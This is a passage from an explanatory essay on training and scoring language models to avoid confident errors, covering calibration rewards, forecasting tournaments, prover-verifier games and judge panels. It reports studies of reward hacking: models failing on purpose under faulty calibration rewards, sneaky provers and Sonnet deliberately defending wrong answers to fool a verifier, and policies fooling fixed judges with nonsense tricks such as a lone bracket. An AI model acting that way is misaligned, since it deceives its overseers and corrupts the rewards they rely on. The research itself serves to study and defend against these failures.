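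Larger models may do better. Moon cites a later case study by Kalai's team in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored below a model that always abstains. A warning can therefore have some effect, but it doesn't reliably keep a model from guessing when it is unsure.

### Building the penalty into training

Developers can instead apply the penalty during training. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model received 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for an error. Without a penalty, the model answered everything and got about 15% wrong. A penalty of 1 point brought errors below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. With a penalty of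 20 points, it stopped answering.

The trade-off was less favourable on competition mathematics. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of problems, but the model then declined to answer 34% of them. A penalty of 1 roughly halved the errors, to 6.25%, and kept 87.6% of answers correct, so it is probably the better choice for most uses.

A model trained this way learns a fixed level of caution. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on varying penalties, stated in each question, and its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points between the mildest and the harshest. Among models trained separately for each penalty, the rate differed by as much as 34 points. This caution can also be brittle. Moon trained a model to abstain when its estimated chance of being right fell below a threshold, and at a threshold of 0.75 it answered 1% of questions.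 When Moon added the request "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 90%, although a request for brevity is no reason to be less cautious.

### Scoring the stated confidence

Another approach is to have the model state its confidence in each answer as a percentage and let users decide how much risk to accept. A nurse checking a dose might ignore anything below 99%, while someone doing a pub quiz would accept 40%. For this to work, the model must expect the highest reward when it reports its actual confidence.

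A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their real probability. Many natural formulas don't do this. Suppose a model's loss is the gap between its stated confidence q and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If its real chance of being right is 60%, its expected loss is 0.6 × (1 − q) + 0.4 × q, or 0.6 − 0.2q. This is smallest at q = 1, so the model does best by claiming certainty.

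Squaring the gap between the stated confidence q and the outcome solves the problem. This gives the Brier score, (q − outcome)², where lower is better. If the claim's real chance of being true is p, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The speaker controls only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Under both scores, the penalty for an error grows with stated confidence, as it does with peer criticism, but at very different rates. For an error stated at 60% confidence, the penalty is 0.36 under the Brier score and 0.92 under the logarithmic score. At 99% the penalties are 0.98 and 4.6, and at 100% they are 1 and infinity.

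*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses the Brier score in a training method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, considers how the answer might be wrong, and states a confidence. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for an incorrect one, minus the Brier score for its stated confidence.

Suppose again that a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it gives its confidence as 0.6, its reward is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, which averages 0.36. If it gives 1.0, the reward is 1 when right and −1 when wrong, which averages 0.20. Understating confidence also lowers the average, to 0.27 for a stated confidence of 0.3. A model that reports its true chance p of being right averages p², so it can also raise its reward by finding the answer most likely to be correct.

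### Results in and out of domain

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of those paragraphs, so that the remaining text often wouldn't justify a confident answer. They compared RLCR with the untrained model, with ordinary training that rewards only correct answers, and with several ways of adding confidence estimates afterwards, such as training a second large model to predict when the first was right.

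To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. An error of 0.03 means stated confidence was off by about 3 percentage points. They then repeated this on six other collections, covering trivia, school mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
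|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward plus a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Penalizing confident errors reduced accuracy on HotpotQA by almost nothing and removed nearly all of the miscalibration there. On other subjects, it removed about half of the miscalibration that remained after right-or-wrong training. Right-or-wrong training had made calibration on those subjects worse than it was before any training, much as Kalai and colleagues would predict. In a separate experiment with training on mathematics, calibration error in mathematics fell from 0.26 to 0.10 while accuracy stayed at about 73%, but the error outside mathematics was still 0.25.

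A model that is right 62% of the time and says "62%" after every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell which answers to doubt. So it also matters how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. Chance gives 50%, and the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward did no better. RLCR reached 69% on HotpotQA and 68% elsewhere, which is useful, but many wrong answers still get high confidence.

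Most of the gain in calibration came from the reward. When the researchers asked the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards to reason about its uncertainty as the RLCR model does, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 even without that reasoning. Instructions alone also did little in the experiments on stated penalties.

However, a confidence number is not always the best tool. Mohamadi and colleagues found that training with their fixed penalties worked better than RLCR-style training whenever the evaluation penalized errors. A developer who knows in advance how heavily errors should count may do well to train for that directly.

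### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

RLCR needs the extra point for correctness because, on the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking. When they trained a small model on the Brier or logarithmic score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four question sets.

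Adding a reward for correctness helps only if it is large enough compared with the penalty for miscalibration. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so an honest attempt must never earn less than that on average. Under RLCR, an honest attempt earns p² on average, where p is the model's chance of being right, and this is never below 0. If the Brier penalty counts double, the average becomes p(2p − 1), and a model with less than a 50% chance of being right does better by failing on purpose. If a logarithmic penalty with single weight replaces the Brier penalty, the break-even point is about 65%.

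Tan and colleagues found that accuracy fell roughly where this arithmetic predicts. On questions like those in the RLCR experiment, training for correctness alone gave 63% accuracy on easy questions and 21% on hard ones, and RLCR's reward gave 63% and 20%. Doubling the Brier term reduced these to 53% and 10%, and the logarithmic version reduced them to 20% and 2%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero, but on another mathematics set the doubled Brier term did hardly any harm. The theory identifies rewards that a model can exploit, but it does not predict when the model will learn to exploit them. Some of the resulting answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is honest, but the model had given up on questions that it could often have answered.

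Rewards that pass the test still differ in how heavily they penalize confident errors. Tan and colleagues compared a range of them and found that models became less overconfident as the penalty for overconfidence increased. The harshest reward combined the Brier and logarithmic approaches and takes away about 3.6 points for a wrong answer given with 99% confidence, compared with 0.98 under RLCR. It produced good calibration on one mathematics set, but on the harder set it cut the small model's accuracy on easy problems from 53% to 33%, although in theory the model had nothing to gain by answering badly. Harsher penalties for confident errors may therefore reduce accuracy in practice.

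The same paper connects these rewards to Kalai's exam rule. Stating a confidence of 0.8 is like answering under every threshold below 0.8 and abstaining under every threshold above it. Averaging the exam scores over all thresholds gives a proper scoring rule. If each threshold t is weighted by 2(1 − t), so that lenient thresholds count for more than strict ones, the average is exactly RLCR's reward.

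### When nobody has the answer key

All of these rewards depend on ground truth, because the penalty can't be computed without the correct answer. In the HotpotQA experiment, a program compared the model's answers with the correct ones, and the model lost reward for each error.

A developer could use a judge's verdict instead, but a proper scoring rule rewards a model for reporting the probability of whatever event is scored. Suppose 60% of a model's proofs are correct, but a lenient judge accepts 85% of all its proofs. If the judge's verdict determines the reward, the model maximizes its reward by stating 85% confidence. That would be a well-calibrated forecast of the judge's approval, but users would take it for the chance that a proof is right. The scoring rule would make confident errors more common even though it worked as designed.

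Under weak feedback, RLCR is useful only if the calibration a model learns on questions with known answers carries over to questions without them. The rise in calibration error from 0.03 to 0.21 suggests that it partly does. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error in unfamiliar subjects is often still high, and that models may be very confident in several contradictory answers. They also tested unfamiliar subjects with trivia and examination questions, which are much closer to HotpotQA than an unsolved research problem is.

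Moon adjusted models' confidence using one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, then applied a confidence cutoff of 0.75 to another, PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. The models answered too many questions and scored worse than if they had declined them all. When Moon adjusted on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the models were too cautious instead. Questions that nobody can check are probably harder, on the whole, than questions with answer keys. A model trained on questions with answer keys is therefore more likely to be overconfident than too cautious on the uncheckable ones, and overconfidence is the more dangerous error.

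Some questions have no answer key yet but will have one later. Once next year's inflation figures are published, for example, the standard Brier score can grade a forecast made today. For questions that events never settle, researchers have tried scoring each answer by how well it predicts the answers others give.

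## Forecasting tournaments and market scores

Public forecasting comes closest to the scrutiny the chemist faces. A forecaster states a probability, a website stores it with its date, and rivals answer the same question. The outcome then settles the question, so nobody has to persuade a judge, and someone who wrote "95%" can't later claim to have meant "probably". Metaculus, one such website, has run tournaments for AI forecasters since 2024, in a series now called FutureEval. The entrants are bots that gather news about a question, pass it to one or more language models and submit a probability based on the replies.

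### Scoring a forecaster against rivals

Metaculus starts from the logarithmic score, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Its *Scores FAQ* defines the peer score as the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100.

| Forecast | Peer score if the bill passes | Peer score if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +42 | −135 |
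| 70% | +4 | +29 |
| 50% | −46 | +106 |

Each column adds up to zero because a forecaster gains only by doing better than the others. If the most confident of the three had said 99% instead of 90%, she would have scored +51 if she was right, 9 points more than at 90%, and −366 if she was wrong, 231 points less.

Comparing forecasters on the same question avoids penalizing them for attempting a hard one, but it also leaves shared errors unpenalized, a weakness it has in common with human peers. If all three forecasters say 99% and the bill fails, all three score 0. Analysts who stay close to the consensus are protected in much the same way, because nobody can fire them all. Metaculus also computes a baseline score, which compares each forecast with a 50% guess. On that measure, each forecaster would score −564 for the same error.

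Prize money depends on the square of a forecaster's total peer score, and a negative total earns nothing. Squaring encourages people to enter every question, but it can reward gambling. A guaranteed total of 100 points is worth 10,000 units of prize share, while a coin toss between 0 and 200 points is worth 20,000 on average. Metaculus considers the scheme essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions, since luck then largely evens out.

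### Paying traders to correct a price

A market scoring rule, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, scores each forecast against the one before it. The market shows a single probability that anyone may change. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the log score of their estimate minus the log score of the estimate it replaced.

Say the market opens at 50%, Ann moves it to 70%, and Ben moves it to 90%. With scores multiplied by 100, Ann wins 34 points and Ben wins 25 if the event happens. If it doesn't, Ann loses 51 and Ben loses 110. The sponsor who opened the market covers the traders' combined winnings, which can't exceed 69 points here. Carla thinks Ann was right and moves the estimate back to 70%. She loses 25 points if the event happens and wins 110 if it doesn't. If the real chance is 70%, she makes about 15 points on average.

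The rule thus rewards critics for correcting overconfidence, while someone who agrees with the estimate and leaves it unchanged earns zero. Ordinary prediction markets such as Polymarket create a similar incentive through trading. A share that pays a dollar if an event happens might sell for 30 cents, which implies a probability of about 30%. A trader can expect to profit only by having a more accurate estimate than the one the price implies.

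### How the bots have done

In the Spring 2026 FutureEval tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. The professionals had three days per question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots had 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast for each question, and did the same for ten leading bots chosen by their performance on other questions.

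Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reports that professional forecasters beat bots by 1.25 points per question, a margin that could easily be chance. If the professionals gave 70% to something that then happened, a gap of that size would mean the bots gave it about 69%. A year earlier the gap was 20 points, which would mean the bots gave it 57%.

The summer tournament ended in a statistical tie, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), published in December. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to a team didn't help by itself, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

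The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and machines. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the first two places in the spring 2026 edition and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by de Neufville, who works with Preseen, reports that on 20 August a bot led the summer edition and AI systems held five of the top ten places. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems finished first and second in September, the first time an AI had won the cup. Each edition has only about fifty questions, so the FutureEval series is better evidence than any single cup.

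ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026 its operator announced likely parity, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system came from the company Cassi AI, and a test of whether its accuracy differed from the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41. That is a failure to find a difference, which is weaker than showing that none exists. The human forecasts also date from 2024, and the institute acknowledges that its way of extending them to later questions becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* doubts that the planned new round of human forecasts will cure the problem for long. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions.)

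### Whether 95% means 95%

A high rank doesn't establish that a bot avoids confident errors, because the score rewards knowledge as well as calibration. A well-informed bot that always states 99% and is right 95% of the time would average −24 points on the log score, while a less informed bot that states 80% and is right 80% of the time would average −50. The well-informed bot would rank far higher, even though its predictions fail five times as often as its stated confidence implies.

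The direct evidence on calibration is less favorable to the bots than the rankings are. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, reports that when analysts shifted bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 to fit how often the events occurred, the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016. Forecasts that were already calibrated would not have improved, but the gain is small compared with the score of 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always saying 50%.

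Other results show that models can be overconfident. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, cite earlier work in which leading models were overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and mostly did worse than someone who always stated the average frequency of "yes". Ye, Wang and colleagues' *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which tested 12 models on events with several possible outcomes, also suggests overconfidence. Without any research tools, the open model gpt-oss-120b picked the right outcome 32% of the time, against 23% for chance, but its Brier score was worse than that of a forecaster who gave every outcome the same probability (0.90 against 0.77). A model that picks outcomes better than chance could hardly score that badly unless it were far too confident.

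Most of this concerns models older than those that tied with the professionals in summer 2026. The best bots have probably improved since then, because a logarithmic score penalizes confident errors so heavily that a team making many of them could hardly have stayed within a point of the professionals. Still, the team combined ten bots, which moderates any single bot's extreme forecast. Metaculus also limits the penalties by restricting yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Its software rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability on the allowed range, so a bot loses no points for its very worst numerical predictions.

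### What the bots add to a market price

ForecastBench draws half of its questions from live prediction markets and shows entrants each market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined how much entrants improve on that price. Of 527 entries with enough settled questions by 11 August 2026, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

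Dominus describes this as losing to the price the entrants were shown, but the calculation appears to use the price on the due date, which reflected ten more days of news. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than someone who copied the price entrants were shown. That is still a poor record, though the entries go back to 2024 and include many weak models.

ForecastBench's own models answered the same questions with and without the market price. On an index where always saying 50% scores 50 points, they typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments to it made their forecasts worse.

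The two entries that came closest to beating the market were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast, so the analysis is compatible with parity between them. But it changes what can be concluded about AI from that parity. Market prices come from traders who lose money when they are wrong, and a bot that stays near the price benefits from their accountability. Good Judgment had pointed to one model whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been given. When Ye and colleagues withheld prices, all 12 of their models did worse than the market. The best model's Brier score was 0.546, against the market's 0.498, although traders may have had information that was missing from the models' news archive. If most traders are ever bots that rely on the price, the price will contain less information for them to use.

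### Training on outcomes or on prices

A developer can also use a model's forecasts to train it, scoring them against either outcomes or market prices. Outcomes are a noisy target, as Levy (2025) illustrates with a die in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, a thesis that appeared as a preprint in June 2026. The right probability for rolling a six is about 17%. In each training step the model produces a batch of forecasts, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the batch's average. If the die shows a six, a forecast of 90% gets more reward than one of 17%, and if it shows anything else, 2% gets more than 17%. The correct forecast scores best on average over many rolls, but an election happens only once. A market price avoids this noise because it is already a probability.

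Levy measured the damage with school arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One copy of a small model earned reward for getting close to the real answer. Another copy earned reward for getting close to a number drawn at random, either 0 or 100. If the real answer was 60, the draw had a 60% chance of being 100. A control copy earned reward only for using the right format. After about 500 problems, the copy trained on real answers got about 75% right and the control about 67%. The copy trained on random draws got about 65% on average, no better than the control.

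Levy then trained small models on the 512 most heavily traded Polymarket questions, giving them a summary of the news and scoring them against the current price. Their forecasts were closer to the market's prices than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. When Levy trained on real outcomes instead, the models ended up answering 50% to every question, which avoids confident errors but gives the user no information.

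The two attempts also differed in their questions and sources of information, so they don't isolate the effect of prices. In an October 2026 note, Levy adds that the training lacked a correction since found to improve calibration, which weakens the results for outcomes. Other developers have had more success training on outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes Foresight-32B, a model trained on past events, which reached a Brier score of 0.179 on Metaculus questions it had not seen, against 0.211 for a much larger model without that training. Levy's argument for prices therefore seems soundest for small models with few questions to learn from.

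Prices also have a drawback as a training target, because a model trained on them learns to predict the traders' opinion, including their mistakes. Scoring a model against a judge's verdict has the same problem, but it is milder with prices because traders lose money when they are wrong and most judges don't. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a related experiment in which Metaculus optimised a prompt (the written instructions to a model) to match the crowd's forecasts. The new prompt matched them better than the old one, but in a live tournament it averaged 2.8 points per question, compared with 4.7 for the old prompt.

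Levy's models also still relied too readily on inaccurate sources after training. One question was whether the ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by 11 July 2025. Given a news summary that wrongly said it had broken, a trained model put the probability at 100%, while the market probability was 0.6%.

### Tuning a bot for prizes

A tournament mainly changes what the makers of bots do, whereas training changes the model itself. The makers win the prize money ($50,000 in the spring tournament) and lose it when their bots err. One maker lost 80 points on a single question by mixing up units. Such losses encourage precautions. In autumn 2025, 86% of the winning makers combined several forecasts, and 38% kept them between a set minimum and maximum.

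Capping a forecast at 97% instead of 99.9% lowers the score by 3 points if the event happens and raises it by 340 if it doesn't, so the cap improves the average score whenever such forecasts fail more than about once in 115 times. The makers add it because they foresee a loss, like the chemist who runs another control experiment. But the cap is usually a line of code that runs after the language model has answered, so somebody who puts the same question to the same model in a chat will still read "99.9%". The model itself has little to lose, although the prompt for Metaculus' own bots begins by telling it that it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job.

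Prizes also encourage makers to exploit flaws in the scoring. Some questions had whole numbers as answers, such as a count of aircraft deliveries, but let forecasters submit a smooth curve over all values. Some makers put their probability in narrow spikes on the whole numbers, which raised their scores without improving the forecasts. This was reward hacking by the makers themselves, who had found the flaw, and Metaculus had to convert the questions to a different format.

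### Questions that settle late or never

Tournament organisers need questions that settle soon, and the spring tournament's questions all concerned events due by May. Longer questions can take years. Only 57 of the 90 market questions that superforecasters answered for ForecastBench in July 2024 had settled by August 2026. Metaculus also annulled 30 of the 327 questions it asked in the spring tournament, so a bot that was unreasonably confident about one of those 30 lost nothing.

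The questions researchers select also leave out much of what people ask a chatbot. Ye and colleagues kept only markets that had lasted more than a week, had regular trading and had enough news coverage to support an informed forecast. These conditions make sense for an experiment, but they exclude obscure subjects, where a model has little information and the most opportunity to make claims it can't support.

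Even among questions that markets settle, skill varied greatly by subject. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1, working without search, had a Brier score of 0.10 on geopolitics and 0.21 on sports. For the later Opus 4.6, geopolitics was the worst of the larger categories, at 0.23. The sample had only 34 geopolitical questions, so the exact figures mean little, but they give no reason to assume that a model good at forecasting one subject will be good at another.

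Neither Levy nor Ye and colleagues tested whether a model trained on forecasts becomes more truthful about medicine or history. It might to some extent, since training with calibration rewards on one set of questions improved calibration on other subjects. But part of what a model learns from forecasting may be how to do research, and better searching helps little with questions that no document answers. When Ye and colleagues trained a model on records of a larger model's work, its Brier score on later events improved from 0.92 to 0.75, while its use of research tools more than doubled.

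A tournament also scores only the final probability. A bot can support a forecast of 70% with an opinion poll that doesn't exist and still score well if 70% was a good estimate. Somebody has to check the explanation to catch the invented poll.

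## Verifier models and panels of model judges

People can't check the explanations behind the millions of answers that a model writes in training, so developers often give the job to a verifier, another model trained or prompted to decide whether an answer or proof is correct. To replace the chemist's critics, a verifier has to catch convincing errors, and training only on a model's ordinary mistakes gives it little practice at this.

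### The prover-verifier game

The prover-verifier game, which Cem Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, deliberately produces convincing errors. A helpful prover tries to get a verifier to accept correct solutions, while a sneaky prover tries to get it to accept wrong ones. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of the game on language models, and it used school arithmetic problems with known answers. Both provers were the same OpenAI model under different instructions. In the main runs, the verifier was about a thousandth the size of that model.

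In each round of training, the verifier learns to score correct solutions to a problem higher than incorrect ones. The researchers then hold it fixed while they train the provers against it. In the next round, they train a new verifier on a mixture that includes the provers' latest solutions, so its training data includes the tricks that fooled the previous one.

The game is designed to achieve completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover always produces a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if provers could follow any strategy, the game has an equilibrium exactly when both properties hold. (In this equilibrium, the verifier commits to a way of scoring, knowing that the provers will exploit it as well as they can.)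 Real networks can only approximate this, and nothing guarantees that training gets close.

The helpful prover's reward depends on whether a solution is correct and on how its verifier score compares with the average for other attempts at the same problem. A correct solution that scores 1.5 above average earns 1.5 points, and a wrong one with the same score loses 1.5. Among above-average solutions, then, more convincing errors lose more points. This resembles the way peers punish confident errors, although the confidence is the verifier's and the prover never states any. But every solution that scores below average loses 1 point, right or wrong, so an error that scores 0.2 above average loses less than a correct solution that scores below average. The researchers chose this rule because training went worse when correctness always took priority.

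### What checkable answers cost

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people could follow the solutions by giving human checkers 45 seconds for each. A model trained only for correct answers did very well on the problems, but its solutions grew long and largely unintelligible, and people became worse at telling right ones from wrong. After several rounds of the game, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the model before training, and far more of the solutions were correct than before. Although no person took part in the training, solutions written to suit a small verifier also suited humans. The sneaky prover's errors also became harder for people to spot, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

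A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable. The researchers couldn't rule out that they had chosen poor settings for these two cases.

The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than the model trained for correctness alone, a drop known as the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the original figures as about 60% and 80%. They attribute the drop to training one model to find the answer and explain it at the same time. In their version, they train a solver only for correct answers and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, must rewrite the solver's work in a form the verifier can check, without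 changing the answer. A sneaky translator, which knows the correct answer, argues for a wrong one.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. A prover trained in the ordinary game got 22.3%. That comparison somewhat overstates the new version's advantage, because the ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could explain much of its poor result. They have shown that the tax can disappear, but they ran no test with human readers, so they haven't shown that the translated solutions are any easier for people to check.

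The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and because the work is split, the translator has to present those answers too. The reward is meant to discourage the translator from making them convincing, but with the published settings, any translation that scores below average loses 2 points, while even the most convincing version of a wrong answer loses less. The translator therefore still has some incentive to argue well for wrong answers, and the system depends on the verifier to reject them.

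Both versions need ground truth, because the verifier learns from solutions that a program has marked right or wrong, and the provers' rewards use the same marks. As with calibration rewards, a developer can't be sure that the training carries over to questions without an answer key.

### Deliberate deception

Developers often prompt an ordinary model to check answers instead of using a verifier trained on many deceptive solutions. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, tested how often deception succeeds against a prompted verifier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received 198 graduate-level science questions with the correct answers, and had to defend a wrong option on each for up to 12 rounds of questioning. The verifier was Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, and its instructions didn't mention deception. Haiku accepted the wrong answer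 in 12 runs (6.1%). When the researchers also told Sonnet that its opponent was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 runs (9.1%), a difference that could easily be chance.

These figures cover only two sets of instructions. A policy trained against Haiku would try thousands of approaches and keep whichever worked, and the figures don't show how well the best of those would do. Sonnet may also be bad at lying, since developers train their models not to deceive. The rates are best read as a lower limit on how often a prover trained to mislead Haiku could succeed.

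Unintended errors got through more often. In runs where Sonnet tried to answer correctly, its initial answer was wrong on 47 of the same 198 questions, and Haiku accepted 7 of those answers unchanged (14.9%). These questions were presumably harder, so Haiku was more likely to lack the knowledge to object. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set, Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers and 25.0% of the right ones, so its approval was of no use to a user. A stronger pair did better on the same questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 73.5% of GPT-5.5's right answers and 36.9% of its wrong ones.

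A verifier doesn't need a record of past deceptions if each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim. For example, if a model claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers, the verifier can use Freivalds' check instead of repeating the multiplication. It multiplies a random list of numbers by the original tables and by the claimed product, then compares the results. A wrong product fails at least half the time, so its chance of passing five checks is at most 1 in 32. The model can't improve these odds because it can't predict the random lists. Zhang and colleagues extend this reasoning to human verifiers who sometimes make mistakes, and with the error rate they assume, that maximum rises only from 3.1% to 3.3%. But, as with Lean, few kinds of claim allow such a check.

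### Training against a single fixed verifier

In the prover-verifier game the verifier gets a chance to learn from its defeats. A fixed verifier doesn't, and a policy trained against it can go on using the same weakness for as long as training lasts. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school arithmetic with the approval of one fixed judge as the only reward. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Wang tried 12 combinations of policy and judge, including these five with the smaller policy:

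| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Answers actually right, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

Average accuracy on unseen problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations. The larger policy gained 5.4 points when Wang rewarded it for correct answers instead, so the judge was the problem in that case. The smaller policy made no clear gain even then, so its failure to improve may have had other causes, though its losses under the weaker judges are harder to explain that way.

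Most of the errors that went undetected were in ordinary, fluent solutions. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge still scored the solution 0.82 out of 1. A confident tone and tidy steps were enough to earn a high score, so the policy received no penalty for the error.

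Wang's results fit better with the idea that judge hacking depends mostly on the judge's own quality than with the idea that it gets worse as the policy outgrows the judge. Judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones before training accepted fewer wrong ones after it. The small policy with the 3-billion judge was further behind its judge than the large policy with the 7-billion judge, yet it fooled its judge about 3.5 times sooner. Twelve combinations are too few to separate the two explanations reliably, and all the models were small. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it was about as good at arithmetic as the policy.

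The weakness a policy finds also depends on the policy. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that were given the correct answer and still accepted nonsense, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". A policy can learn a trick only if it happens to try it and the judge rewards it. Lyu and colleagues therefore defined a trick's exposure as how often the policy produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it.

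Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per training step. A trick that appears in 4% of them and succeeds 60% of the time is rewarded about 6 times per step. Another that appears in 1% and succeeds 90% of the time is rewarded about twice. The policy will probably learn the first trick sooner, even though the second is more likely to fool the judge when it appears. In all 12 of the main runs where a policy came to exploit its judge, it first exploited the trick with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first trick in only 6 of those runs.

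All of this happened on hard problems. As in Levy's experiments, the training algorithm reinforces answers that score above the average of their batch, here eight answers to the same problem. On easy problems, most of the eight earn a reward anyway, so a successful trick is reinforced only a little. On hard problems, it may be the only answer that earns anything, and the researchers calculate that it is reinforced about 2.6 times as strongly. If that holds more widely, training will reinforce judge hacking most on the questions where a model is least likely to succeed honestly, which are often hard to check.

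The policies rarely used these tricks unprompted. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model contained one, and the researchers had to plant examples in its training data before any policy exploited a judge. The results therefore predict which trick spreads once a model has learned several, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice.

Lyu and colleagues also found that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to whether policies will exploit it. A model fine-tuned as a verifier was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the original model. But on hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned model in all three runs and the original in one. Fine-tuning had increased the share of problems on which the model accepted a lone bracket as an answer from 13% to 63%. Wang's judges had no such fine-tuning, which may be why the better ones held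 up. Blocking a known trick didn't solve the problem either, because when the researchers blocked the trick that had worked, the policy exploited a different one 10 or 20 steps later.

### Whether several judges make a community

Just as scientists rely on more than one critic, developers often replace a single judge with a panel that votes. Panels help most when their members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of questions and exactly two on another 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

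Error correlation measures how far judges are from making mistakes independently. At 0, one judge's mistake doesn't change the chance that another is wrong, and at 1, the judges are always wrong together. If each judge is right 80% of the time, the chance that a second judge is wrong when the first is wrong equals 0.2 + 0.8 × the correlation. At a correlation of 0.95, that chance is 96%.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured these correlations by asking the same model to judge the same pairs of answers several times. Copies of Qwen3 models had correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. For models from the company MiniMax the figure was lower, between 0.66 and 0.71. To predict how a panel will do, the researchers assume that each question has its own level of difficulty, which all the judges share. A high correlation then means that nearly every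 judge gets a given question right or nearly every judge gets it wrong. Applied to the three judges above, their formula gives these results:

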